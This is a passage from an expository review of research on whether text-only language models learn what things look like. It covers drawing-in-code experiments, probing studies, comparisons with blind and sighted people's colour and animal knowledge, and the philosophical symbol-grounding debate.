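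To score each picture, the researchers had CLIP rank all the captions in its category by how well they matched it, then checked how high the true caption ranked. Scores fell as the subjects became more complex, though the models still drew some scenes successfully, including a car-shaped birthday cake. The drawings usually lacked texture and precise outlines, and objects that should have touched often did not. Every model had trouble drawing digits in every programming language.

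The researchers then reversed the task. People had two minutes to draw an object or a scene on a screen, and software recorded each drawing as code. The models received the code and had to choose the right description from five.

| Model | Objects (%) | Scenes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 14 | 22 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 23 | 38 |
| GPT-4 | 23 | 21 |
| Guessing | 20 | 20 |

Because the test had only 162 objects and 113 scenes, 38 per cent is the only score clearly above chance. Sharma and colleagues conclude that models, unlike people, can fail to recognise things they draw very well.

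The size of this gap is uncertain because the two tests used different pictures. A model asked to draw a frog can choose the most standard one, but in the recognition test it has to identify whatever a stranger drew in two minutes. Sharma and colleagues did find that the models failed mainly on unusual depictions. Code recorded from a drawing also lacks the comments and names, such as "roof", that programmers use to label parts. Testing models on their own drawings, with such labels removed, would measure the gap more directly.

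In a third test, the researchers repeatedly told a model that its code did not accurately represent the subject and asked how it could do better, without saying what was wrong. After 20 rounds, GPT-3.5's drawings were nearly as good as GPT-4's. They were also better than the best of 20 separate attempts, so the improvement did not come just from having more tries. A model can therefore have learned more than a poor first drawing shows.

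Finally, Sharma and colleagues used about 80,000 of the drawings to train a vision network without labels. They blended the drawings with one another to get 1.3 million training images. To test the network, they kept it fixed and trained a linear classifier on its output to sort photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet categories.

| Images used to train the network | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 4.4 |
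| Fractals | 23.9 |
| Drawings, without GPT-4's | 33.6 |
| All drawings | 36.2 |
| Abstract images from 21,000 human-written programs | 44.8 |
| Those abstract images and all drawings | 46.0 |
| Photographs of places | 55.6 |

The drawings were much more useful than fractals, even without GPT-4's contribution. But the abstract images were more useful still, and adding the drawings to them raised accuracy by only 1.2 points. This shows that a network can learn a lot from images that don't depict particular objects. As with the nested brackets in the training experiments, a gain in visual accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the training material contained knowledge of how things look.

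### Separating the layout from the code

Nedungadi and colleagues designed their August 2026 study to separate composing a picture from writing the code for it. They tested eight models that they describe as trained only on text and code, with 8 to 34 billion parameters. The models wrote short Python programs to draw on a canvas of 24 by 24 squares. They could use six commands that the researchers made for the test: fill the canvas, colour one square, or draw a rectangle, circle, line or polygon.

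In the translation task, the prompt stated the whole geometry without naming the subject. It might ask for a red circle centred on row 12, column 12, with a radius of 10 squares, but never for a red sun. For each shape, the score is

overlap = area covered by both the stated and the drawn shape / area covered by either.

If the prompt asks for a 4 × 4 square and the model draws it one column too far to the right, the requested and drawn squares share 12 units of area and together cover 20, so the overlap is 0.6, which was also the pass mark. Every model had a median overlap of 1.0, and 98 per cent of the 13,920 attempts passed. Shapes placed at random averaged 0.07.

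In the layout task, the prompt described a subject, such as a sitting cat or a traffic light, and the model had to choose the positions. Each model drew 150 prompts eleven times. Two vision models rated the pictures from 0 to 5 on shapes, colours, positions, completeness and how well they matched the prompt. The table gives the first judge's scores, and the last column shows how they changed when the models drew the same prompts in SVG.

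| Model | Translation, mean overlap | Layout score | Change with SVG |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 32B | 0.993 | 3.57 | +0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0.994 | 3.44 | +0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 0.995 | 3.30 | +0.15 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.992 | 2.92 | +0.26 |
| GLM-4 9B | 0.991 | 2.87 | +0.39 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.980 | 2.41 | +0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.929 | 2.03 | +0.51 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 0.984 | 1.75 | +0.76 |

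Almost all the models translate equally well, so trouble with the commands cannot explain why their layout scores range from 1.75 to 3.57. Size doesn't explain it either, because the model with the most parameters came last. CodeLlama filled nearly the whole canvas with one colour in 12 to 27 per cent of its attempts, depending on the type of prompt.

The order of the models is more reliable than their scores. The second judge scored about 0.9 points higher on average but ranked the eight models in the same order. Two people also compared 350 pairs of pictures. In 74 pairs, both people preferred the same picture and the first judge gave the two pictures different scores. The judge also scored the preferred picture higher in 61 of those pairs.

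Everyday objects and whole scenes were the hardest subjects, but prompts that combined several elements scored slightly higher on average than prompts for one recognisable thing (2.69 against 2.45). Nedungadi and colleagues attribute this to the coarse canvas. Drawing a recognisable cat takes finer detail than drawing a small hexagon inside a large one.

The translation task is close to copying, since the prompt and the commands use the same rows and columns, and it covers a narrow range of shapes. In an extra test with 13 hand-drawn icons, two Qwen models perfectly reproduced the eight made of filled shapes but averaged only 0.73 on the five with unfilled outlines. The canvas could draw outlines, but the instructions did not explain how.

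### How much could be memorised drawing code

The researchers invented their own commands because the web is full of SVG files and developers increasingly tune models to write SVG, so a model that draws a good SVG house may be recalling one from its training data. Every model scored higher with SVG than with the invented commands (last column of the table), by an average of 0.37 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.26 to 0.47). Smoother edges do not account for the gain, because the researchers reduced the SVG pictures to a grid of 24 by 24 squares before scoring them.

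Nedungadi and colleagues suggest that the models had more practice with SVG. This is plausible, but SVG also offers ellipses, curves and repeating patterns, which the invented canvas lacked, and the SVG instructions explained how to repeat a tile. Testing the models on an invented language with all the features of SVG would isolate the effect of practice.

*PainterBench* (2026) found a similar advantage for SVG over a set of drawing tools. One model's drawings had an average recognisability rating of 0.40 with SVG and about 0.33 with the tools, compared with 0.53 for a sample of human drawings. The model may have learned from images, but the result is further evidence that drawing scores depend partly on the medium.

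The canvas was invented, so the models cannot be copying whole programs they have seen. But they may remember a layout, such as the proportions of a house, from SVG files and convert it to the new commands. The translation task shows that they are very good at such conversions.

Unusual requests would help show whether a model is recalling familiar drawings or composing new ones. Asked for a house with its door in the roof, a model that relies on remembered houses should tend to put the door in the wall. Nedungadi and colleagues plan to test rare combinations. Evidence of recall would mainly count against the claim that these models can compose new arrangements, since remembering the usual layout of a house is also a kind of knowledge about houses.

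### What a model has settled before it draws

Nedungadi and colleagues looked for signs that the models plan a drawing before they write any code. They fitted linear probes to the models' activations at that point, using 145 prompts. They divided the canvas into 36 blocks, and for each block the probe predicted how often the model drew something there across its drawings for that prompt. As a baseline, they made the same predictions from the words in the prompt.

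In all eight models, the activations predicted better than the words, with R² higher by 0.16 on average. Averages of the models' token vectors from before the first layer predicted no better than word counts, so the improvement comes from the models' processing of the prompt. Shuffling the activations among the prompts reduced R² to about zero.

Such a probe may recover only the layout that anyone would expect from the prompt. Given "a house on a hill", most models would put the hill at the bottom and the house above it, but one model might also tend to put the house on the left. For each of two models, the researchers split the average layouts into a shared part, given by the average of the other seven models' drawings, and the model's own departures from it. The table gives R² for each part.

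| Model and part of the layout | From the prompt's words | From activations | Estimated maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 32B, shared | 0.289 | 0.550 | – |
| GLM-4 32B, own | −0.014 | 0.005 | 0.883 |
| Gemma 2 27B, shared | 0.293 | 0.573 | – |
| Gemma 2 27B, own | −0.029 | −0.005 | 0.941 |

The maximum comes from checking how well one half of a model's drawings predicts the other half. This maximum is high, so the models have consistent habits of their own, but the probe could not find these habits in the activations. In the example, the probe could predict the hill at the bottom but not the house on the left.

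Nedungadi and colleagues conclude that the models encode the layout a prompt implies, but not the particular layout they will draw. Their evidence for the second point is suggestive but not conclusive, because a linear probe with 145 examples could miss habits that the activations record in a more complicated way, and the researchers split the layouts for only two of the eight models.

They also compared each model's repeated drawings of the same prompt. The similarity in layout depended mostly on how much randomness there was in the model's choice of tokens, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between the two. Similar drawings are therefore poor evidence that a model works from a stable internal picture.

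### Moving a shape in an unfinished drawing

The researchers then took 731 programs that the same two models had written and cut each one off after its first drawing command. They put back the second command, either unchanged or with new coordinates, and had the model continue the program. The versions differed only in the digits of the coordinates.

The results are clearest for programs whose second command completed the picture. The table gives the percentage of continuations in which the model drew something more.

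| Second shape | GLM-4 32B (%) | Gemma 2 27B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Left in place | 43.8 | 2.5 |
| Moved to an area the original drawing left empty | 84.6 | 41.2 |

In the second row, the shape typically moved 9 squares. A smaller move, typically 4 squares, raised the rates by only 8 points for GLM and 16 for Gemma.

The model's next step depended on where the existing shapes were, which would not have happened if it had decided in advance to fill the background, draw a circle and stop. Nedungadi and colleagues take this as evidence that the models compose a picture step by step, checking what the code has drawn so far.

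However, a model that had planned the whole picture might behave the same way, drawing a second circle in the right place if the first was in the wrong one. The positions of the added shapes could distinguish these explanations, but the results were mixed. Gemma tended to fill the place the shape had been moved from, while GLM did not. The intervention alone therefore doesn't rule out a plan. Step-by-step composition still better explains the two experiments together, because the probes found no specific plan beforehand.

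The intervention also edits the code rather than the activations. It shows that the models use the positions already written in a program, but not that they use the layout the probe decoded from the prompt. To test that, researchers would have to edit the decoded layout in the activations and see whether the shapes move to match.

### Newer models and larger canvases

*PixelBench* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve newer models on pixel art in November 2026. The 100 tasks are 75 new pictures and 25 edits of existing ones, on canvases of up to 256 by 256 pixels. A model writes a drawing program, runs it, looks at the result and revises the code. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored each picture from 0 to 100. Astra also came first, but ten raters with professional art backgrounds ranked it first too, and their order of the twelve models closely matched the one from Astra's scores (a rank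 correlation of 0.96).

Five of the models could not view images, so they read their pictures as grids of characters, with one character per pixel. Not all of them are text-only models:

| Model | New pictures | Edits | Trained on images? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 76.3 | 74.0 | Yes |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 75.4 | 73.6 | Unknown |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67.7 | 66.4 | Probably not |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 66.9 | 61.4 | Probably not |
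| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 57.9 | 48.7 | Probably |

Hong and colleagues list DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as a model without image input, yet they also used it as an alternative judge that looked at the pictures. The *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* report describes a model with a vision encoder, so it does accept images. The developers of Qwen3.5 present it as a step towards "native multimodal agents". The GLM-5 report lists only text data but does not cover GLM-5.3 Flash. DeepSeek V4 Pro and V4 Flash are the most likely to be text-only, although PixelBench used versions from July and August 2026, which could include later training.

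V4 Pro scored 67.7 on new pictures, about the same as the 68.1 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which could view its work. The human raters preferred Gemini's pictures, ranking them seventh out of twelve on average and V4 Pro's ninth. V4.1 Flash scored about 9 points more than V4 Flash on new pictures, but that lead doesn't measure the benefit of training on images, because V4.1 Flash is also considerably larger and has a different design and different training data.

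Hong and colleagues compared the four models that the raters ranked lowest, including both V4 models, with the four ranked highest. About 5 per cent of program runs failed in each group, so, as in the study by Nedungadi and colleagues, writing working code was not the main difficulty. Rectangles, circles and ellipses produced 48 per cent of the lower-ranked group's drawn pixels, against 30 per cent for the higher-ranked group. The lower-ranked group also left more areas in a single flat colour.

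The output format mattered even more here than in the comparison with SVG. In one variant, the models had to write out every pixel in a single answer, without drawing commands. On canvases up to 32 pixels across, Astra scored 80.8, almost the same as with the tools, while V4 Flash fell from 70.9 to 43.2. On the largest canvases, V4 Flash produced no valid pictures, although it had scored 62.9 with the tools. A test that allowed only pixel grids would have made V4 Flash look almost unable to draw.

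### What a model gains by looking at its drawing

Hong and colleagues also ran Astra without letting it view its pictures. It kept the same tools and instructions but had to read each picture as a grid of characters.

| Astra's setting | New pictures | Edits |
|---|---|---|
| Can view its work | 82.3 | 88.0 |
| Cannot view its work | 80.5 | 77.8 |

The drop for new pictures is too small to mean much. When Astra repeated all the tasks twice with viewing allowed, it scored 81.8 and 80.3 on new pictures, and the second score is slightly below the one it got without viewing. On edits, the repeats scored 86.5 and 85.8, so the fall to 77.8 without viewing is much larger than the variation between runs.

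When a model draws a new picture, it writes the code for the roof itself, but to edit someone else's picture it first has to find the roof among thousands of characters. Hong and colleagues likewise attribute the result to the need to understand a picture that someone else drew. Consistent with this, Sharma and colleagues had earlier found that models drew from descriptions better than they recognised other people's drawings from code.

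Astra learned from images during training and kept that knowledge when the researchers turned off its view, so the experiment measures the value of looking at a particular picture, not of visual training. To measure the value of visual training, researchers would need to have two models draw without looking. Both would have the same design and text data, but only one would also be trained on images.

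## Comparison with people, sighted and blind

People blind from birth are the closest human comparison for a text-only model, because they learn about colour through language, as well as much of what they know about the look of things they never touch. The philosopher John Locke doubted that language was enough. He thought a blind person who learned that marigolds are yellow might take "yellow" to mean their texture.

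Later research contradicts Locke. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) recounts that a blind four-year-old called Kelli knew that people can perceive colour only with their eyes. Blind adults also know that red is like orange and unlike blue or green.

Blind people are an imperfect comparison for text-only models because they can also touch, hear and move. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind people used gestures less often than sighted people to convey animals and objects too large to handle, but just as often to convey objects that people can hold. Models are also trained on far more text than a person could read. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, cite an estimate that GPT-3's training text equals 20,000 years of human reading.

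### What blind people know about animals

Kim and colleagues tested 20 adults blind from birth and two groups of sighted adults, 20 in the laboratory and 35 online. In the main task, participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals, in print or Braille, into piles of similar animals. They did this separately for shape, skin texture and colour.

For each pair of animals, the researchers calculated the share of blind and of sighted participants who put both in the same pile. They then correlated the two sets of shares, much as Abdou and colleagues compared models' colour terms with CIELAB. They also compared the piles with the animals' evolutionary relationships. The last column below shows how often sighted people chose the same words to describe their piles, from 0 (never) to 1 (always).

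| Feature | Blind and sighted groups | Sighted group and evolution | Blind group and evolution | Agreement on words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.47 |

Blind and sighted people agreed least about animals' colour, even though colour was the easiest feature to describe. If blind people mainly remembered sighted people's descriptions, they should know most about colour. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it has wings and feathers, but not that its breast is red.

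The blind participants' answers fit this explanation. Asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich had the most different shape, 65 per cent of sighted participants chose the parrot, while 63 per cent of blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that is not a bird. Half of the blind participants wrongly said that hippos, like most land mammals, have fur. More than half correctly said that sharks have scales, while most sighted participants said skin because the scales are too fine to see easily.

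### Inference or word statistics

Two groups of researchers objected that Kim and colleagues had underestimated what blind people could learn directly from language. Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan (*Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, 2019) gave similar tasks to static embeddings, which have no mechanism for inference. The similarities between animals' vectors correlated significantly with how both blind and sighted participants had sorted the animals by shape, texture and colour. The embeddings also captured which animals are related, so word statistics could supply the knowledge of kinds from which blind people infer animals' appearance.

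Lewis and colleagues also compared the embeddings with judgements of words about light, such as "twinkle" and "sparkle". The correlation was 0.59 for sighted people and 0.63 for blind people. The two groups' judgements correlated at 0.90 with each other, so the embeddings captured only part of what the groups shared.

Kim and colleagues made the same point about animals in their reply, *Inference is key to learning appearance from language* (2019). On every feature, blind and sighted people agreed more with each other than with the embeddings. The embeddings also produced errors that people never make, such as assigning feathers to goldfish. This is good evidence that people do more than these embeddings do, but weaker evidence against learning from word statistics in general, because language models learn from those statistics far better than the embeddings do.

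The other objection was to the assumption that people often mention what they can easily describe. In *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) counted colour words in 750 million words of film and television subtitles. For 23 of the 30 animals, the most frequent colour was not the typical one. "White elephant", for example, was more common than "grey elephant". Because of this reporting bias, blind people could rely on descriptions and still have unreliable knowledge of animal colours. Ostarek and colleagues also called the inference theory circular, since people have to learn about kinds of animal from language too.

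Kim and colleagues replied in *Language, but not co-occurrence statistics, is useful for learning animal appearance* (2019) that blind people still named an animal's typical colour more often than any other, so blind people were not simply repeating the most frequent word. A listener can also infer from the phrase "red panda" that most pandas are not red.

### Why blue is cold

The subtitle counts cover only direct descriptions, but word statistics can also link a colour to a property through other words. In *How do blind people know that blue is cold?*, van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan (2021) argued that word statistics encode these links. In *Implicit communication of word meaning through co-occurrence*, van Paridon and Lupyan then traced where the links come from.

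Twelve people blind from birth and 150 sighted people rated nine colours on 17 scales, such as cold to hot and unripe to ripe. Their ratings were then predicted from a static embedding trained only on fiction, using Grand and colleagues' semantic projection to place the colours on the same scales. The standardised effect, which is 0 when the embedding predicts nothing, was 0.40 for sighted people and 0.33 for blind people.

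The researchers then removed sentences from the training text and retrained the embedding. Removing every sentence that contained both a colour word and a word from one of the scales, such as "blue" and "cold", made no meaningful difference. Removing sentences with words that connect the two, such as "ice", weakened the predictions substantially. People had suggested these 242 words in a separate survey.

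The second cut removed 31 per cent of the text and the first only 1 per cent, so some of the damage may come from having less text. Van Paridon and Lupyan report no comparison with a random cut of the same size. But they also recorded how each sentence changed the embedding during training. Nearly all of the thousand sentences that moved "blue" most towards "cold" contained only one of the words "blue", "cold" and "hot". One described cold seaside air without mentioning "blue".

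This result weakens Kim and colleagues' reply about subtitles, because blind people could still be learning from indirect associations even though they clearly don't copy the most frequent colour word. However, the two sides tested different knowledge. Many words can link "blue" with "cold", while few words other than "grey" itself indicate that a hippo is grey.

### Objects without a familiar colour

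In 2021, Kim, Bedny and two other researchers asked 20 blind and 19 sighted adults how likely two objects of the same kind were to have the same colour. Blind people agreed with one another much less than sighted people did about the colours of particular objects. But both groups judged that two lemons or two stop signs were more likely to match than two cars. New objects provide a harder test of whether word association can explain such judgements, because nobody has written about them.

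Sighted and blind participants followed the same pattern for invented objects from an imaginary island. According to Emma Barratt of the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest*, the researchers conclude that sighted and blind people in one culture develop similar intuitive theories of colour. Because the objects were invented, participants couldn't have memorised facts about them. They might still have relied on associations with the words that described the objects, so the result is evidence that they inferred their answers, but not proof.

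In a similar test, reported in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4, as well as 19 blind and 59 sighted adults, how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape. In each pair, having many colours would help one object do its job (a fairy-tale book, for example) but would be useless or distracting for the other (an instruction manual).

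The table gives correlations for the number of colours, averaged over individual participants, and for the difference within each pair, calculated from group averages.

| Comparison | Number of colours | Difference within pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Two sighted groups | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Blind and sighted people | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 and sighted people | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4 and blind people | 0.50 | 0.60 |

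Blind people's estimates also correlated at 0.82 with other people's ratings of how useful many colours would be for each object. Hauptman and colleagues take this as evidence that blind people reason about what the maker intended. GPT-4 gave more colours to the same kinds of object, but the researchers leave open whether it reasoned similarly or relied on memory.

These findings suggest that GPT-4 and blind people learn about colour in partly different ways. The within-pair results are weak evidence for this, since GPT-4 agreed with blind people at least as well as sighted people did. GPT-4's low correlation with sighted people is also imprecise, because it is based on only 30 pairs, and the true value could plausibly be between about −0.1 and 0.55.

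Blind people and language models differ more clearly in their knowledge of particular facts. Hauptman and colleagues report that in earlier research only half of blind participants said that bananas are yellow. GPT-4 correctly gives brown as the color of aardvarks and pink as the color of axolotls. A model that can store thousands of such facts from text has less need to infer them.

The participants' explanations support the inference theory. For example, one blind participant said that colours in a fairy-tale book "grab a kid's attention". GPT-4's explanations are less informative. It justified its answer about manuals with "most I've seen", although it had never looked at a manual. Hauptman and colleagues describe this version of GPT-4 as text-only, whereas Xu and colleagues treat GPT-4 as trained on images.

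Guilbeault and other researchers tested colour metaphors on people and on GPT-3.5, which is more clearly text-only. They asked more than 500 men with normal vision and more than 150 colour-blind men which colours best matched various words, and put each question to GPT-3.5 more than 100 times, according to Stanford University (2025). The abstract in Neuroscience News' *Can AI Truly Grasp Colorful Metaphors Without Seeing Color?* reports that the two groups of people gave very similar answers. GPT's answers were consistent but considerably different from both groups'. Colour-blind men still see many colour differences, so their agreement with men who have normal vision is weaker evidence of what language can teach than agreement from people blind from birth would be.

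### Ratings of 4,442 words

Xu and colleagues tested a much wider range of knowledge by comparing GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's ratings of 4,442 words with people's ratings on 18 features. Seven features concern emotion, general properties such as size, and how easily a word brings an image to mind. The other eleven measure how strongly people experience the concept a word names through each of six senses and through actions with five parts of the body. The models received the same instructions as the people and rated every word four times.

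| Feature | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the seven non-sensory features | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Median of the eleven senses and body parts | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| How good or bad the concept is | over 0.90 | over 0.90 |
| How easy it is to imagine | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Experience through sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Action with the foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

On individual ratings, GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another for four of the six senses, but for only one of the five body parts, the hand and arm. GPT-3.5 did not reach that level for any of these five features. In the version of the study published in 2025, agreement was weakest for movement.

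Xu and colleagues attribute GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 partly to training on images. GPT-4 improved more on features that were more closely related to vision in people's ratings, with a correlation of 0.77 across the 18 features. The pattern weakened when they compared the features with one unrelated to vision instead.

Better instruction-following could also explain much of this. Rating how strongly people experience a banana through sight takes little knowledge of what bananas look like. GPT-3.5 already had a good deal of visual knowledge by other measures, so its correlation of 0.27 may partly reflect trouble with the rating scale. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI has disclosed too little about the two models to isolate the effect of images.

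*Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) found that larger models' ratings were closer to people's, but GPT-4's were closer than those of GPT-4o, a later model that also learned from images. Every model's ratings differed more from people's than people's ratings differed from one another.

### Comparing sensations instead of rating words

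Models look more human-like when asked to compare sensations. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to judge the similarity of pairs of pitches, loudness levels, colours, consonants, tastes and timbres (the qualities that distinguish a violin from a flute). The models' answers correlated significantly with people's in all six areas. They also reproduced the colour wheel and the pitch spiral, in which notes an octave apart lie close together.

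The two kinds of test require different information. To judge similarity, a model can use the description of each stimulus. Colours came as hex codes, which a model can compare number by number. If a prompt gives three tones as 220, 311 and 440 hertz, the first two are numerically closest. People may hear the first and third as more alike because they are an octave apart. A model can combine the numbers with written knowledge, since music textbooks explain that doubling the frequency raises a note by an octave.

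To rate how much people experience a word such as "give" through their legs, a model has no measurements to work from and must estimate something that writers seldom mention. It must also use the numerical scale as people do, giving similar ratings to quite different words. Similarity judgements, by contrast, depend only on relations between the stimuli.

The tests also cover different senses. Four of Marjieh and colleagues' six areas are kinds of sound, and none involves touch, smell or movement, so their results don't conflict with the poor ratings for movement. They describe their results as a lower bound on how much perceptual information language contains. That is reasonable for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, but less so for GPT-4, which may have been trained on images.

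### What abstract words bring to mind

People also connect abstract words to experience. "Art" might remind someone of a painting, a concert or a feeling of awe. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, May 2026) tested whether 21 language models make similar connections.

In the main experiment, models listed four properties or situations for each of 293 abstract nouns. Another model sorted the answers into four categories: senses and movement, emotions and internal states, social life, and verbal association. For each category, the researchers correlated how often each noun prompted such answers from models and from people, then averaged the four correlations. The best model averaged 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people.

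The leading models examined in detail gave more verbal associations than people and mentioned emotions and internal states less. They mentioned the senses and movement about as often as people did, but for different words. GPT-5.4, for example, had a correlation of only 0.33 in that category. Larger models did not reliably do better, and the models resembled one another more than they resembled people.

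The people answered questions about German words, which the researchers translated into English for the models. Translation probably isn't the main cause of the gap, because a second experiment with 235 other abstract words gave nearly the same result (at most 0.37 for the models, against 0.92 for people). Errors in sorting the answers don't explain the gap either, since sorting three models' answers by hand hardly changed their scores.

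The gap was much smaller when Chlapanis and colleagues asked the models for ratings, replicating an earlier study in which people rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, including colour, touch and emotion. The best model came within about 0.1 of the human correlation, and larger models generally did better. The models evidently had much of the relevant information, but when they could answer freely they did not use it as people do.

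Chlapanis and colleagues also found features related to the senses and to social life in the activations of two Gemma 3 models. Strengthening either kind of feature made the models list more properties of that kind, so the information can influence what the models write.

Many of the 21 models learned from images, but this did not close the gap, so missing visual experience is unlikely to be the main cause. Later training may contribute, since developers teach chatbots to give useful, impersonal answers, and a definition of "justice" is more useful to most users than a memory of being treated unfairly. But the researchers found that instruction tuning did not account for the whole gap.

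Blind people also sometimes know things they don't use spontaneously. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier study in which most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour to group them.

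## What the philosophical arguments about grounding establish

When a person blind from birth says that bananas are yellow, the sentence is about bananas and their colour. Philosophers disagree about whether the same sentence from a text-only model is about anything or gets its meaning only from its readers. Their disagreement is about grounding, which is whatever connects a symbol to the thing it stands for.

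### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer program could have a meaning of their own. The words in a book mean something because readers understand them. Harnad thought the same was true of the symbols in AI programs of the time that worked by rearranging symbols according to rules.

Harnad imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry explains unfamiliar characters with more unfamiliar characters. A person who already speaks another language might manage it, as codebreakers have with ancient scripts, because they can draw on that language and on their experience of the world. Harnad thinks someone with no first language could not do it.

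*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) confirms part of this mathematically. Every dictionary contains circular definitions, as when "big" means "large" and "large" means "big", so nobody can learn all its words from definitions alone. But a reader who already knows a suitable starting set of words can learn all the others. In Harnad's example, a person who can recognise horses and stripes reads that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and could then identify a zebra at first sight. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad adds that people learn far more words through their senses than the smallest such set contains.

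A text-only model has no starting set, but it has much more than a dictionary, because billions of sentences also show how often people use each word and which words appear near it. The proof about circular definitions doesn't cover that information. Experiments that link text to images also suggest that a small starting set can be enough to link much more. One method used 500 captioned photographs to match thousands of others to their captions fairly well, though those 500 pairs had to come from outside the text.

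### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020) applied the problem to language models in *Climbing towards NLU*. In their story, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it learns to predict the replies. It then cuts the cable and takes one person's place.

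The octopus handles small talk well. When the other person describes a new coconut catapult, the octopus can only send something like "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus has no useful answer.

The argument behind the story has three premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language. Bender and Koller write it as M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs that each join an expression to an intent that a speaker can use it to convey.
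2. Text contains only the expressions, which don't carry enough information to work out the other half of each pair.
3. Language models learn only from text.

If all three are true, language models do not learn meaning. More text would not help, because it would still supply only one half of each pair.

Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus would eventually give itself away. In 2019, they told GPT-2 that a bear was chasing them and they had only sticks, and it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" By 2023, as *The Vector Grounding Problem* points out, language models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. The prediction has not held up well, but plausible answers do not refute the second premise. Bender and Koller's basic point is that the octopus could not pick out a coconut from a group of objects.

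Bender and Koller accept that the third premise has exceptions. Public code, for example, includes tests that pair inputs with the correct outputs, so a model could learn something about what programs do as well as how they look. They count this as partial grounding, provided the developers have equipped the model to recognise and interpret the tests. Most of the debate concerns the other two premises.

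### Meaning as a role among other concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the first premise. They argue that a word's meaning comes mainly from its conceptual role, which is how the concept it expresses relates to other concepts.

Their main example is "postage stamp". Most people picture a small piece of paper, but a country could issue stamps made of glass, or stamps larger than a house for very large parcels. We would recognise these as stamps because someone pays for them and attaches them to a letter to have it delivered. The relations to "payment", "letter" and "delivery" do more to fix the meaning than any object we have seen. Other words, such as "justice", refer to no object we could point to.

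Text can reveal these roles because people's concepts shaped what they wrote. Piantadosi and Hill compare this with inferring a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which gravity causes. They accept that the octopus lacks part of the meaning of "coconut", including what one looks like. But they treat this as a gap in a concept that already has some meaning, like the concept of water before anyone knew its chemical composition.

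This is a good reply to the claim that text-only models have no meaning at all. It works less well for words like "red", which matter most here, because the look of red is central to what most people mean by the word, while a stamp's appearance is incidental to what a stamp is.

Other philosophers reject the reply even for abstract words. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) maintains that a model's "and" has no meaning, although "and" is the kind of word that conceptual roles explain best. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that the theory traditionally also requires sensitivity to how concepts combine and what follows from them. Experiments can test for this sensitivity. The text-only models of 2024 did poorly on spatial relations, often failing to work out that an object in front of someone will be on their right after they turn left.

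### Recovering reference from structure

A different reply accepts that meaning requires a link to the world but rejects the second premise. People write about the world they live in, so relations between words partly mirror relations between things. If the two sets of relations are similar enough and irregular enough, only one way of pairing words with things will fit.

Some translation software already works like this. It learns word vectors for two languages from separate texts, then looks for the pairing that lines up the two sets, without using a dictionary. *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?* (2020) explains that such methods assume the two sets have nearly the same structure. Bender and Koller acknowledge that if this method became as accurate as ordinary machine translation, it would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they add that it might instead show that accurate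 translation doesn't require understanding.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* uses the same reasoning against the octopus argument. It cites experiments in which a few known pairs were enough to line up a language model with a vision model, and the match extended to new concepts.

Bender and Koller considered a harder case, a model that learns from text and from a large collection of photographs with nothing to connect them. They said the model could not answer questions about the photographs because its training data would contain no information about which words go with which things. But Balestriero and LeCun used the method of Schnaus and colleagues to match a text-only model to a vision model without paired examples, and together the two models could sort new photographs into categories far better than chance. Although the images and captions came from one collection, this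 is strong evidence that text carries some of the information Bender and Koller thought was missing.

The photographs are essential to this result, because a text-only model on its own has nothing to match its words against.

### The colour circle

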